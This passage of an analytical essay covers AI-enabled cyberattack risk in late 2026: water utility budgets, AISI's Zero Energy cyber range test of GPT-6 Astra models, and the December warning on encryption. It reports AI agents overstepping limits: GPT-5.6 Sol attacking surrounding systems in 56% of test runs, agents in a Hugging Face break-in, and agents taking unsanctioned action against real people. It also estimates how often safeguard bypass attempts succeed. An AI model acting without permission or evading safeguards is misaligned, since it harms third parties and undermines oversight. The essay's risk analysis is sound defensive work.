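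The main drawback of this approach is false alarms. A utility that cuts off remote access whenever an agency publishes a warning will soon exhaust its staff and annoy its council. Responding only to warnings about controllers the utility owns removes most of the false alarms, but this requires an accurate equipment list, which many small utilities don't have. Each response should also have an end date, so that an emergency measure doesn't continue for years because nobody wants to be responsible for cancelling it.

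### Replacing equipment over several years

The FBI and the EPA recommend that operators keep a rolling 12-month forecast of equipment reaching the end of its life, and review it every quarter with purchasing staff. The forecast should list each device's owner, location and retirement date. If a replacement is late, the operator should isolate the old device and set a firm date for removing it.

A 12-month forecast is too short for some of this equipment. If a controller takes 24 months to replace and first appears on the list 12 months before its maker ends support, the utility will run it without updates for a year. The forecast should cover at least the longest replacement time, plus some extra time in case a tender fails.

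The order of replacement also matters. Suppose a utility replaces 40 controllers at an even pace over 24 months, and eight of them could cut off the town's water. If it replaces those eight first, they are gone in about five months. If it works through the sites in alphabetical order, the last of the eight may stay in place for two years. But staff are most likely to make mistakes at the beginning, when they are still learning the new equipment, so it is probably worth doing one unimportant site first, even though this delays the others by a couple of weeks.

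### A budget for a small water utility

Suppose a small utility expects a successful attack to cost $1 million, counting repairs, overtime and the cost to residents. It puts the chance of such an attack at 2% a year now, rising to 10% a year from the date when attackers have AI that is good at industrial systems. One adviser thinks that date is six months away, and another thinks it is 36. The utility plans over five years and can buy three things:

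- A secure gateway for remote access costs $40,000, takes two months to install and stops 60% of successful attacks.
- Outside monitoring during the second year costs $8,000 and stops 30% of the attacks that would get past the gateway.
- New controllers cost $400,000, take 24 months to install and stop 80% of the attacks that would get past the gateway.

All of these figures are assumptions. If the threat date is six months away, the gateway works for four months at the lower risk and four and a half years at the higher one, so the expected loss it avoids is

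**$1 million × (4/12 × 2% + 4.5 × 10%) × 60% = $274,000**

or $6.85 for every dollar spent. The table gives the same calculation for each purchase and each date.

| Purchase | Loss avoided per dollar, threat in 6 months | Loss avoided per dollar, threat in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | $6.85 | $3.85 |
| Monitoring in the second year | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| New controllers, over 5 years | $0.24 | $0.18 |
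| New controllers, over 20 years | $1.44 | $1.38 |

The gateway is worth buying whichever date the utility assumes, so the utility can order it before the advisers agree. Even with the later date, the gateway would pay for itself if an attack cost more than about $260,000.

The threat date does change the decision about monitoring. In the second year, the service is worth its price only if the danger has arrived. The utility could sign a contract now that lets it start the service at short notice, then wait for a trigger before starting it.

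The choice of planning period affects the case for new controllers far more than the threat date does. Over five years they appear to cost far more than they save, but they may last for 20, and over that period they pay for themselves on either date. The 20-year figures are generous because they ignore interest and assume that equipment bought today will still stop 80% of attacks in the 2040s. But they also leave out the cost of replacing the old controllers when they wear out, which understates the value of buying new ones now.

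The $1 million includes losses that the utility itself may not pay. If a café closes for two days because of a boil-water notice, the owner bears the cost. If only $200,000 of the loss falls on the utility and the threat is 36 months away, the gateway would avoid only $0.77 of the utility's own losses per dollar spent, and a manager who looked only at the utility's accounts would reject it. This is a good argument for outside money or a legal requirement.

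### Who helps small utilities

In *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, Jones (2026) reports that support grew after the July attacks for stricter oversight of utilities and more funding for them. By October, several new efforts aimed to lower the cost of protection. Sabin mentions initiatives from the White House, which has focused on Texas, and from AI companies including Anthropic. She also reports that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, set up a foundation for American utilities. She does not give the budgets for these efforts or the number of utilities they will reach.

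If each of the country's 152,000 public water systems needed the $40,000 gateway from the example, the total cost would be about $6.1 billion. If one in ten needed it, the cost would be about $600 million. Anthropic offered $100 million in model use for Project Glasswing. Divided equally among the water systems, that would come to about $660 each, and utilities couldn't use the credits to pay for electrical work.

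Mussington criticised Glasswing in May for leaving out small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals, writing that it "protects the protected". He proposed giving them access through the federal agencies responsible for each sector. Anthropic has since admitted more organisations from these fields, which partly answers his criticism. But he also pointed out that these operators have no security teams able to run such tools. This weakens his own proposal, because a town with no security staff would have nobody to fix the flaws the tools found.

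Public money might go further if it went to installers and equipment makers. An installer that set up the same kind of modem at 200 utilities could correct all of them with one design and a few months of visits, and it has the records and staff to do so. This would risk paying companies to repair their own bad work, so a programme would need to limit payment to equipment that met the standards of its time.

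For now, a small utility can ask for help from the EPA's technical assistance programme for water cybersecurity or from CISA's regional offices. Both depend on federal budgets. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that recent cuts and uncertainty about grants leave communities "more vulnerable to future cyberattacks".

Booz Allen has called for a binding deadline for operators to be ready. A deadline would give utility managers a strong argument when they ask the council for money. Voluntary advice has a poor record, since many controllers were still exposed more than three months after the April warning. Booz Allen would also benefit, because utilities that had to meet a deadline would need to hire firms like it.

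The EPA has already tried to require basic protections. During the Biden administration, it told states to check the cybersecurity of their water utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. A new requirement would probably face the same opposition unless Congress passed a law and funded it.

A law could set a short deadline for taking controllers off the internet and require each utility to publish dates for replacing its old ones, starting with those that could cut off the water. A single deadline for both would be a mistake, because most utilities could disconnect their controllers from the internet within 90 days but none could replace every old one in that time. An inspector could check from outside whether many utilities had disconnected their controllers by scanning for exposed equipment.

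## The Zero Energy test and the British warning of 1 December 2026

Taking equipment off the internet keeps out attackers who have no other way in, but it doesn't stop one who already controls an employee's laptop. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the best evidence so far of what AI models can do once inside a network. Two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to resist them, in every run they completed. The same day, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their risks.

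### What a cyber range adds

In a typical single task, a model attacks one target to find a hidden piece of text. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that on a cyber range, the model has to plan an attack across a whole network, link many steps together and recover when one fails.

Models with similar scores on single tasks can differ greatly in this broader ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Sol succeeded 94% of the time on short network-attack tasks and Astra 100%, but on long scenarios with many stages, Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%.

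As with exploits that take several steps, a small gain in reliability at each stage greatly improves the chance of completing the whole attack. If any failure ended a 21-stage attack, a model that got each stage right 94% of the time would complete it 27% of the time, and one that managed 98% would complete it 65% of the time. The odds on a range are better than this because a model can go back and try another route, so ranges test recovery as well as accuracy.

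In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts in one report and three times in a later one. These samples are so small that if two versions of Mythos were equally good, the later one would still succeed at least three more times than the earlier one in about one comparison in eight.

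AISI had left a weak route into these undefended ranges for the models to find. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after gaining access to the network, The Record reported.

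### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models before releasing them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out its top rating, "Critical", for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. A model gets this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

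- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise a new attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A system is hardened when its owner has closed unnecessary openings and tightened the settings. Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerned the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI then made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The condition requires the model to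 work alone, but OpenAI did not report how much the experts steered it.

Irregular was more cautious. It gave Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". For example, one of the browser exploits Astra built for Irregular worked only because the testers had switched off a major protection.

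Irregular's categories are a poor guide to how far Astra was from solving an Elite challenge. Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, yet Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and only 30% of the Medium ones. Sol's success rate was nearly the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, at 14%, 15% and 17%.

The Critical rating also required OpenAI to guard against the model acting without permission, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation those agents had been taking. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but it gives little evidence of what Astra can do for somebody who asks it to attack.

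### Every completed run

Zero Energy tested the second of OpenAI's conditions more directly. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company manages its office, administration and research accounts in three separate systems. Administrators have a dedicated computer for sensitive work, and security software on the machines responds automatically to threats.

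AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login details. The model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. Nobody had planted a way to do this, so the designers could not be sure one existed.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
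| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, so the medians are better figures for planning. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. As Thesis9 points out, building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

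Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence of reliability than six in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this range is probably higher. Twelve runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 99%, though, and the difference would matter to an attacker who gets only one chance before being detected.

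AISI was struck that the models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The range may partly explain the difference, since models in the earlier ranges could follow a planted route and may not have needed to do research. Sol's failure on the same network is better evidence that the models had improved, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

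AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They got a perfect score, so later models can improve only on time and cost. GPT-6 Astra appeared about five months after Mythos Preview, so a range that takes five months to build may be out of date when it is finished. AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. It cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result is better evidence that progress has continued than of how fast it has been.

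### What survives the test's limits

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect public use, so they do not show that any customer can buy a break-in for $168. But a frontier model can already carry out this kind of attack, so F, the time until one can, is zero. D, the time until attackers can get such a model, depends on how well the safeguards work and how soon somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

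OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 independent methods would have about an 83% chance of at least one working. The danger is lower than that figure suggests, because a 15-hour attack needs more than one successful trick, and OpenAI may notice the attempts and close the account. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Approved security users can use a version that refuses fewer requests, so a stolen account of theirs could be valuable.

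Zero Energy had automatic protections, but no person or AI system investigated the alarms. For a company that has a security team, this is the test's most important limit, because the result does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or caused damage on a live network. It does show that these automatic protections and a careful design were not enough without somebody watching.

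Irregular's tests suggest that the models have improved least at staying hidden. On its evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. But a faster model gives defenders less time to notice it. If staff had a 10% chance of spotting an attack in each hour, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would go unnoticed about 1% of the time, one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about 20%, and one as long as the fastest run about 57%. A company that watches its alarms only during office hours is worse off, because a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at six in the evening would be over by half past nine the next morning.

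The set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they were in much the same position as an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore showed that the models could go from a foothold to full control, but not that they could break in from the internet. This result still matters because attackers often get a foothold by stealing a password or deceiving an employee. The next version of the range will test starting from the internet and starting from a foothold separately.

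The error is also a small piece of evidence about real networks. Specialists designed this one and a national security agency reviewed it, yet it still contained a mistake. A company with a smaller team and years of accumulated changes has probably made several.

Zorz lists other conditions that made the models' work easier. The computers had no patches from September or later, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. The test therefore doesn't show whether a fully patched network with every protection running would have withstood the attack. The comparison between models is more reliable, because Sol probably had the same advantages and still failed.

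The Zero Energy network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten equipment that builds up in an old company. Its size could have helped or hindered the models, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security, so the result is a poor guide to how often an attack on a typical company would succeed.

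Several conditions also held the models back. AISI kept the range off the internet, which was sensible because agents with open internet access in another of its evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI's *Incident Report*). But a real attacker could look things up and download tools. Better supporting software, a larger budget or an experienced human guide could also have improved the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for what the models can do on a network like this one, but their chances against an alert security team could be lower.

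### From a test result to national advice

Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It thought the organisations most at risk were those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the basic certificate, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding set of standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, and said the test was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

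That judgement is careful but hard to use. "A proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%, and "possible – perhaps likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. Criminals without AI already break into companies that lack basic protections, so the statement would be true on almost any reading. A company that already has Cyber Essentials learns little from the statement about its own risk.

The NCSC said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date, and that organisations may need to review risks they had accepted as manageable. Companies often accept a weakness because exploiting it would cost an attacker more than it would earn. Suppose an attack in 2025 needed $20,000 of expert labour and had a one-in-ten chance of earning $50,000. The expected return was $5,000, so the attack would lose money on average. If a model can do the same work for $168, the attack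 becomes profitable on average even though the company has changed nothing.

The $168 covers only the use of the model. Real attacks will cost more because an attacker also has to get round the safeguards, find a foothold and turn the stolen data into money. The reasoning holds as long as the total stays below $5,000. It also applies to assessments more recent than the NCSC's cut-off. An assessment written in June 2026 predates both Astra models, so a company that finished its review in the summer has reason to reconsider any risk it accepted because attackers would need rare skills.

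The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. With that lag, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and March, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May. If attackers then need three months to make use of a model that matches GPT-6 Astra, an organisation that started work on 1 December has four to six months, in which it could isolate its remote access. An organisation that read "during 2027" as a deadline of December 2027 could finish six months or more after attackers had begun using such a model.

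KBY Technologies describes three priorities in the NCSC's advice:

- **Systems connected to the internet.** Organisations should remove the connection wherever they don't need it. For the rest, they should know what is exposed, maintain it quickly enough, and be able to detect suspicious activity, isolate the system and recover it.
- **Old systems.** If staff cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it. Until then, they should assume that somebody may already have broken into it.
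- **Everything else.** Organisations should use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device, or at least require a second proof of identity. They should also test their backups, practise responding to an attack and remove unsupported software.

This order does not follow from the Zero Energy test. The models started with access to internal systems, so the test gave almost no evidence about attacks from the internet, which come first on the list. It is most relevant to detecting an intruder who is already inside and to being able to isolate and recover systems. There are good reasons to start with internet-facing systems, such as the July attacks on exposed water controllers and the speed at which AI now finds flaws. But a company that has already reduced its exposure should probably work on monitoring next.

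### Why the advice is not new

The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* summarises the change as doing the same things faster. In May the NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. At the launch of its annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, explained why the old advice still applied. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports him as saying that the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

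Zero Energy makes that argument less complete, because its designers had already followed many of the usual recommendations and the models devised new techniques to get past them. Good basic protection is still worth having, since most attackers look for easier targets and the models needed many hours even with a head start. But an organisation that has done the basics and has nobody watching its network now has a reason to worry that it did not have in the spring. The NCSC could have said this more prominently, because organisations that receive the same list every few months will find it hard to tell what has changed, and some will stop reading it.

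### Does one test justify the warning?

The test and the warning are open to obvious objections. AISI tested one company's models on one simulated network, with their safeguards off and no defenders responding. The models also got an accidental head start. AISI and the NCSC are both parts of the British government, and the NCSC had reviewed the range's design, so the warning does not independently confirm the result. Martin reported in November that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered flaws.

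However, the NCSC did not rely on one test. A month earlier it had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents and published a forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). Irregular had measured a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra on different targets, though it worked with OpenAI on this. One success is also enough to show that something is possible, and the NCSC claimed little more than that. The absence of more attacks is weak reassurance, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for only about two months and its public version had safeguards.

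Expensive measures need more evidence than cheap ones. If a break-in would cost a company £500,000, a review of its risk assessment that takes £4,000 of staff time pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a break-in by 0.8 percentage points. Replacing an old system for £400,000 would have to lower that chance by 80 percentage points over the system's life. Despite its limits, the Zero Energy result easily justifies the review, and probably also the removal of unused internet connections. It does not justify the replacement by itself, because that decision also depends on how long the old system would otherwise stay in service and whether the company can isolate it.

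A company could get more relevant evidence by hiring testers to attack its own network from an ordinary employee's laptop and recording how long its staff take to notice. If the staff take more than 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished before anybody noticed.

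## The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

The secure gateways that water utilities install, the passkeys the NCSC recommends and software updates all depend on encryption. A day after AISI published the Zero Energy results, three American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use today. Because no single patch can repair a weakness in the underlying mathematics, operators have to replace the encryption method in every system that uses it, which can take years.

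### What encryption protects and what replaces it

When someone opens a bank's website, their computer and the bank's have to agree on a secret key while anyone on the network may be listening. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with pairs of related numbers, one public and one secret. In RSA, the oldest widely used method, the public number is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the primes from the product is harder, and for a number of 925 digits no publicly known method would finish on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

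The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. Someone who broke a public-key method could therefore read private messages and forge signatures.

A large enough quantum computer could do both, because it could solve the RSA and elliptic-curve problems quickly. In *Migrating to post-quantum cryptography*, John H describes such a machine as much larger and more capable than any that exists. Such a computer would help far less against AES, the cipher that scrambles the data once both sides have a key. Post-quantum cryptography therefore replaces the public-key methods and keeps AES. The NSA's list of approved algorithms, as Stern (2026) presented it, keeps AES-256 and adopts ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for most signatures.

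Both new methods run on ordinary computers. They rely on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard. NIST, the American standards institute, published both methods as standards in 2024.

### What the agencies and companies said

The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

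The NSA also published its own notice that day, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. In it, the agency told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, together with the existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat", and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA had thus endorsed two descriptions of the danger within hours. They are compatible, because a threat can be serious for military secrets without being immediate or widespread, but many readers saw only one.

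That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing on "something" that was "a big deal", and told people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

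On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a statement on both companies' websites (Anthropic 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies had told the government promptly. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They will also move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and will finish the critical systems sooner.

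One company's discovery might have been luck, but two companies made discoveries separately within months, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could do the same. That developer could find the same mathematics without stealing anything, and it now knows there is something to find. Secrecy therefore gives defenders some time, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

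### A second discovery that confused readers

On 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's push as following from that research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the connection was unclear. The companies resolved the question on 5 December, when they stated that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

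The undisclosed weaknesses give operators a reason to leave the old encryption methods. The lattice papers, taken alone, might seem to be a reason to distrust the new ones, and a manager who confused the two pieces of news could postpone the move the agencies wanted.

The lattice attack is not practical. Cryptographers who reviewed it at Anthropic's request said it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already out of reach, and described its scale as "galactic". Anthropic agreed that it had no consequences for today's systems, but said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more orderly kind that both standards use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the AI companies had evidently been attacking the new standards and this was the best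 they had found. That is reassuring about the models of 2026 but is weaker evidence about those of 2028. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that the British agency told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

Some readers also got the impression that a quantum computer had arrived. Hale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told industrial operators that quantum computing "is" here. Small quantum computers exist, but the NSA had not announced one that can break encryption. A plant engineer who thought it had might shut down a remote connection that was safe to keep for now.

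### The argument for calm

Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Officials had not said that anyone had broken current encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

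The computer scientist Steven Bellovin made a fuller case in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He thinks the warning matters in practice, and suspects that an AI system has found a method about good enough to threaten some elliptic curves. But the NSA addressed the warning to people who guard secrets that have to last 75 years or more. An adversary who records their encrypted messages today can wait decades to read them. Most people have few such secrets. Bellovin, for example, doesn't much mind who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years.

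*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the urgency. AI is getting better at mathematics, so surprises are likely, and the government knows how slowly it changes its own systems. It gave agencies until December 2009 to start signing their internet addresses, which protects against forged ones. Nearly 17 years later, NIST can still find federal addresses without signatures. An agency with that experience would tell people to hurry even if the new attack were far from practical.

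Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thinks the danger is closer. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The list includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but omits RSA. The NSA also accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary choices for some certificates. Because the warning came from AI companies and did not mention progress in quantum hardware, Valsorda infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

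Hurst replies that the NSA already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, so the same list could have appeared even if nobody had found a new attack. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm per broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean that it is insecure. These replies considerably weaken the argument from the list, but they have less effect on the inference about ordinary computers. The statement of 5 December makes that inference more plausible, because weaknesses that only a future quantum computer could exploit would hardly justify rewriting two companies' schedules.

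The argument from short-lived secrets also covers only the risk of someone reading old messages. A forged signature could harm people who have nothing to hide. If an attacker could sign a false software update for a phone, the owner would be at risk even if their purchases revealed nothing sensitive.

### What remains undisclosed

As Hurst points out, the agencies did not name the affected algorithms, say how much strength they had lost, or estimate what an attack would cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The NCSC also said the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice-based ones.

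A discovery that would "impact the security" of the curve could have no practical effect or could create an emergency, depending on how much strength is lost. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. If a new method cut that to 2^100, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete the attack. At 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

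The official wording fits the first case better, but Valsorda noticed that "immediate and widespread" leaves room for an attack that only a few rich governments could afford. Whitehouse and the companies later dropped "widespread" and said there was no immediate threat, which makes his reading less likely. But the companies also added "to the public", which may not rule out a threat to targets such as foreign ministries.

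### Mosca's inequality

An operator can still plan without knowing the date of a practical attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test that uses three lengths of time:

**x + y > z**

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to migrate, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the encryption. If the inequality holds, some of the data is already at risk or will be before the migration ends.

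This is the preparation margin with one more term subtracted for secrets. The attackers' time, F + D + A, is z, and the operator's time, P, is y. The margin is z − y for a pump controller and z − y − x for a secret. We subtract x, the time the secret must be kept, because an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later.

Suppose a hospital has records that must stay secret for ten years and needs five years to migrate, so x = 10 and y = 5. If attackers break the old encryption in year 12 (z = 12), anything the hospital sent with it after year 2 will still be sensitive. The hospital keeps using the old encryption until year 5, so three years of its traffic (x + y − z) are exposed. If it migrates in one year instead, x + y falls to 11 and nothing is exposed.

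The faster migration stops being enough if the code breaks sooner. The table assumes that an attacker has recorded everything.

| Code breaks in | Exposed traffic, y = 5 | Exposed traffic, y = 1 | Part sent before today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 3 years' worth | None | None |
| 8 years | 7 years' worth | 3 years' worth | 2 years' worth |
| 2 years | 13 years' worth | 9 years' worth | 8 years' worth |

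In the second row, migrating four years sooner protects four years of traffic. But even an overnight migration would not protect the two years of traffic the hospital sent before today. The last column depends only on x and z, so spending more on faster migration can't change it. The hospital can make some recordings less useful, for example by changing every password it has sent, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis.

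Recording a signature today doesn't help an attacker forge one before the code breaks, so x is zero for a login or a software update, and a migration that finishes before the break gives full protection. Bellovin's readers mostly have a small x, so they can worry less about recordings, but they have the same z as everyone else.

The AI discoveries may have made z smaller, and nobody outside a small group can say by how much. Before December, most planners tied z to the arrival of a large quantum computer, and that date was already uncertain. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) that viable machines could arrive before governments finish their upgrades around 2031. If an attack works on ordinary computers, an operator who watches only quantum hardware could miss it.

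### Deadlines before and after the warning

The table compares the main dates. The last column uses Mosca's inequality to estimate how long the old encryption must hold for data that has to stay secret for ten years, if the organisation finishes on its latest listed date.

| Who | Before 2 December | After | Old code must hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, most important systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures | No new date, but pressure to move faster | 2040 |
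| US agencies, everything else | 2035 | No new date | 2045 |
| Britain, priority systems | 2031 | Unchanged | 2041 |
| Britain, everything else | 2035 | Unchanged | 2045 |
| Google | 2029 | No new date reported | 2039 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 | 2037 |

The American dates come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Matishak and Martin report that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish, with the earlier dates for high-value and high-impact systems. Otto wrote that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. The accounts would agree if Otto meant only the high-value and high-impact systems, but an agency should check the order before planning around either date.

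New equipment for national security systems has an earlier deadline. It must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, under a rule the NSA made well before the warning.

The British timetable has a stage before the two in the table. Silicon Republic's *UK cybersecurity agency releases post-quantum guidelines* reports that by 2028 organisations should know which services need upgrading and have a plan. The NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* describes the dates as indicative and the work as a mass technology change that will take years. On 2 December the NCSC called for urgent action, but only in line with that timetable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, still advised most users to take a "measured approach" and to improve their general security.

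The only organisations known to have brought their dates forward by years are the two that made the discoveries. That is the best public evidence that z has become shorter, since changing every system in a few months is expensive and disruptive. But it isn't proof, because both are young companies with modern systems, both are unusually attractive to spies, and both would look strange if they raised the alarm and then took until 2030 themselves. A bank with software from the 1980s can't copy their schedule, but it has reason to ask whether it can protect its most sensitive connections before 2031.

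### What an operator has to do

The work starts with an inventory. The NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key agreement, signatures and certificates, the signed files that confirm the identity of a website or device. Many organisations have never made such a list, because the encryption came inside products they bought. Daniel Shiu of the encryption company Arqit told SC Magazine UK that even this step is "not trivial", and that working out which systems have an easy fix takes skills that good security specialists may not have.

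The next step is to rank the systems using Mosca's inequality. For secrecy, the systems whose data stays sensitive longest go first, so a hospital would move its genetic records before its catering orders. For signatures, operators should start with the equipment that takes longest to change. The NSA also told operators to sort the equipment they cannot patch separately.

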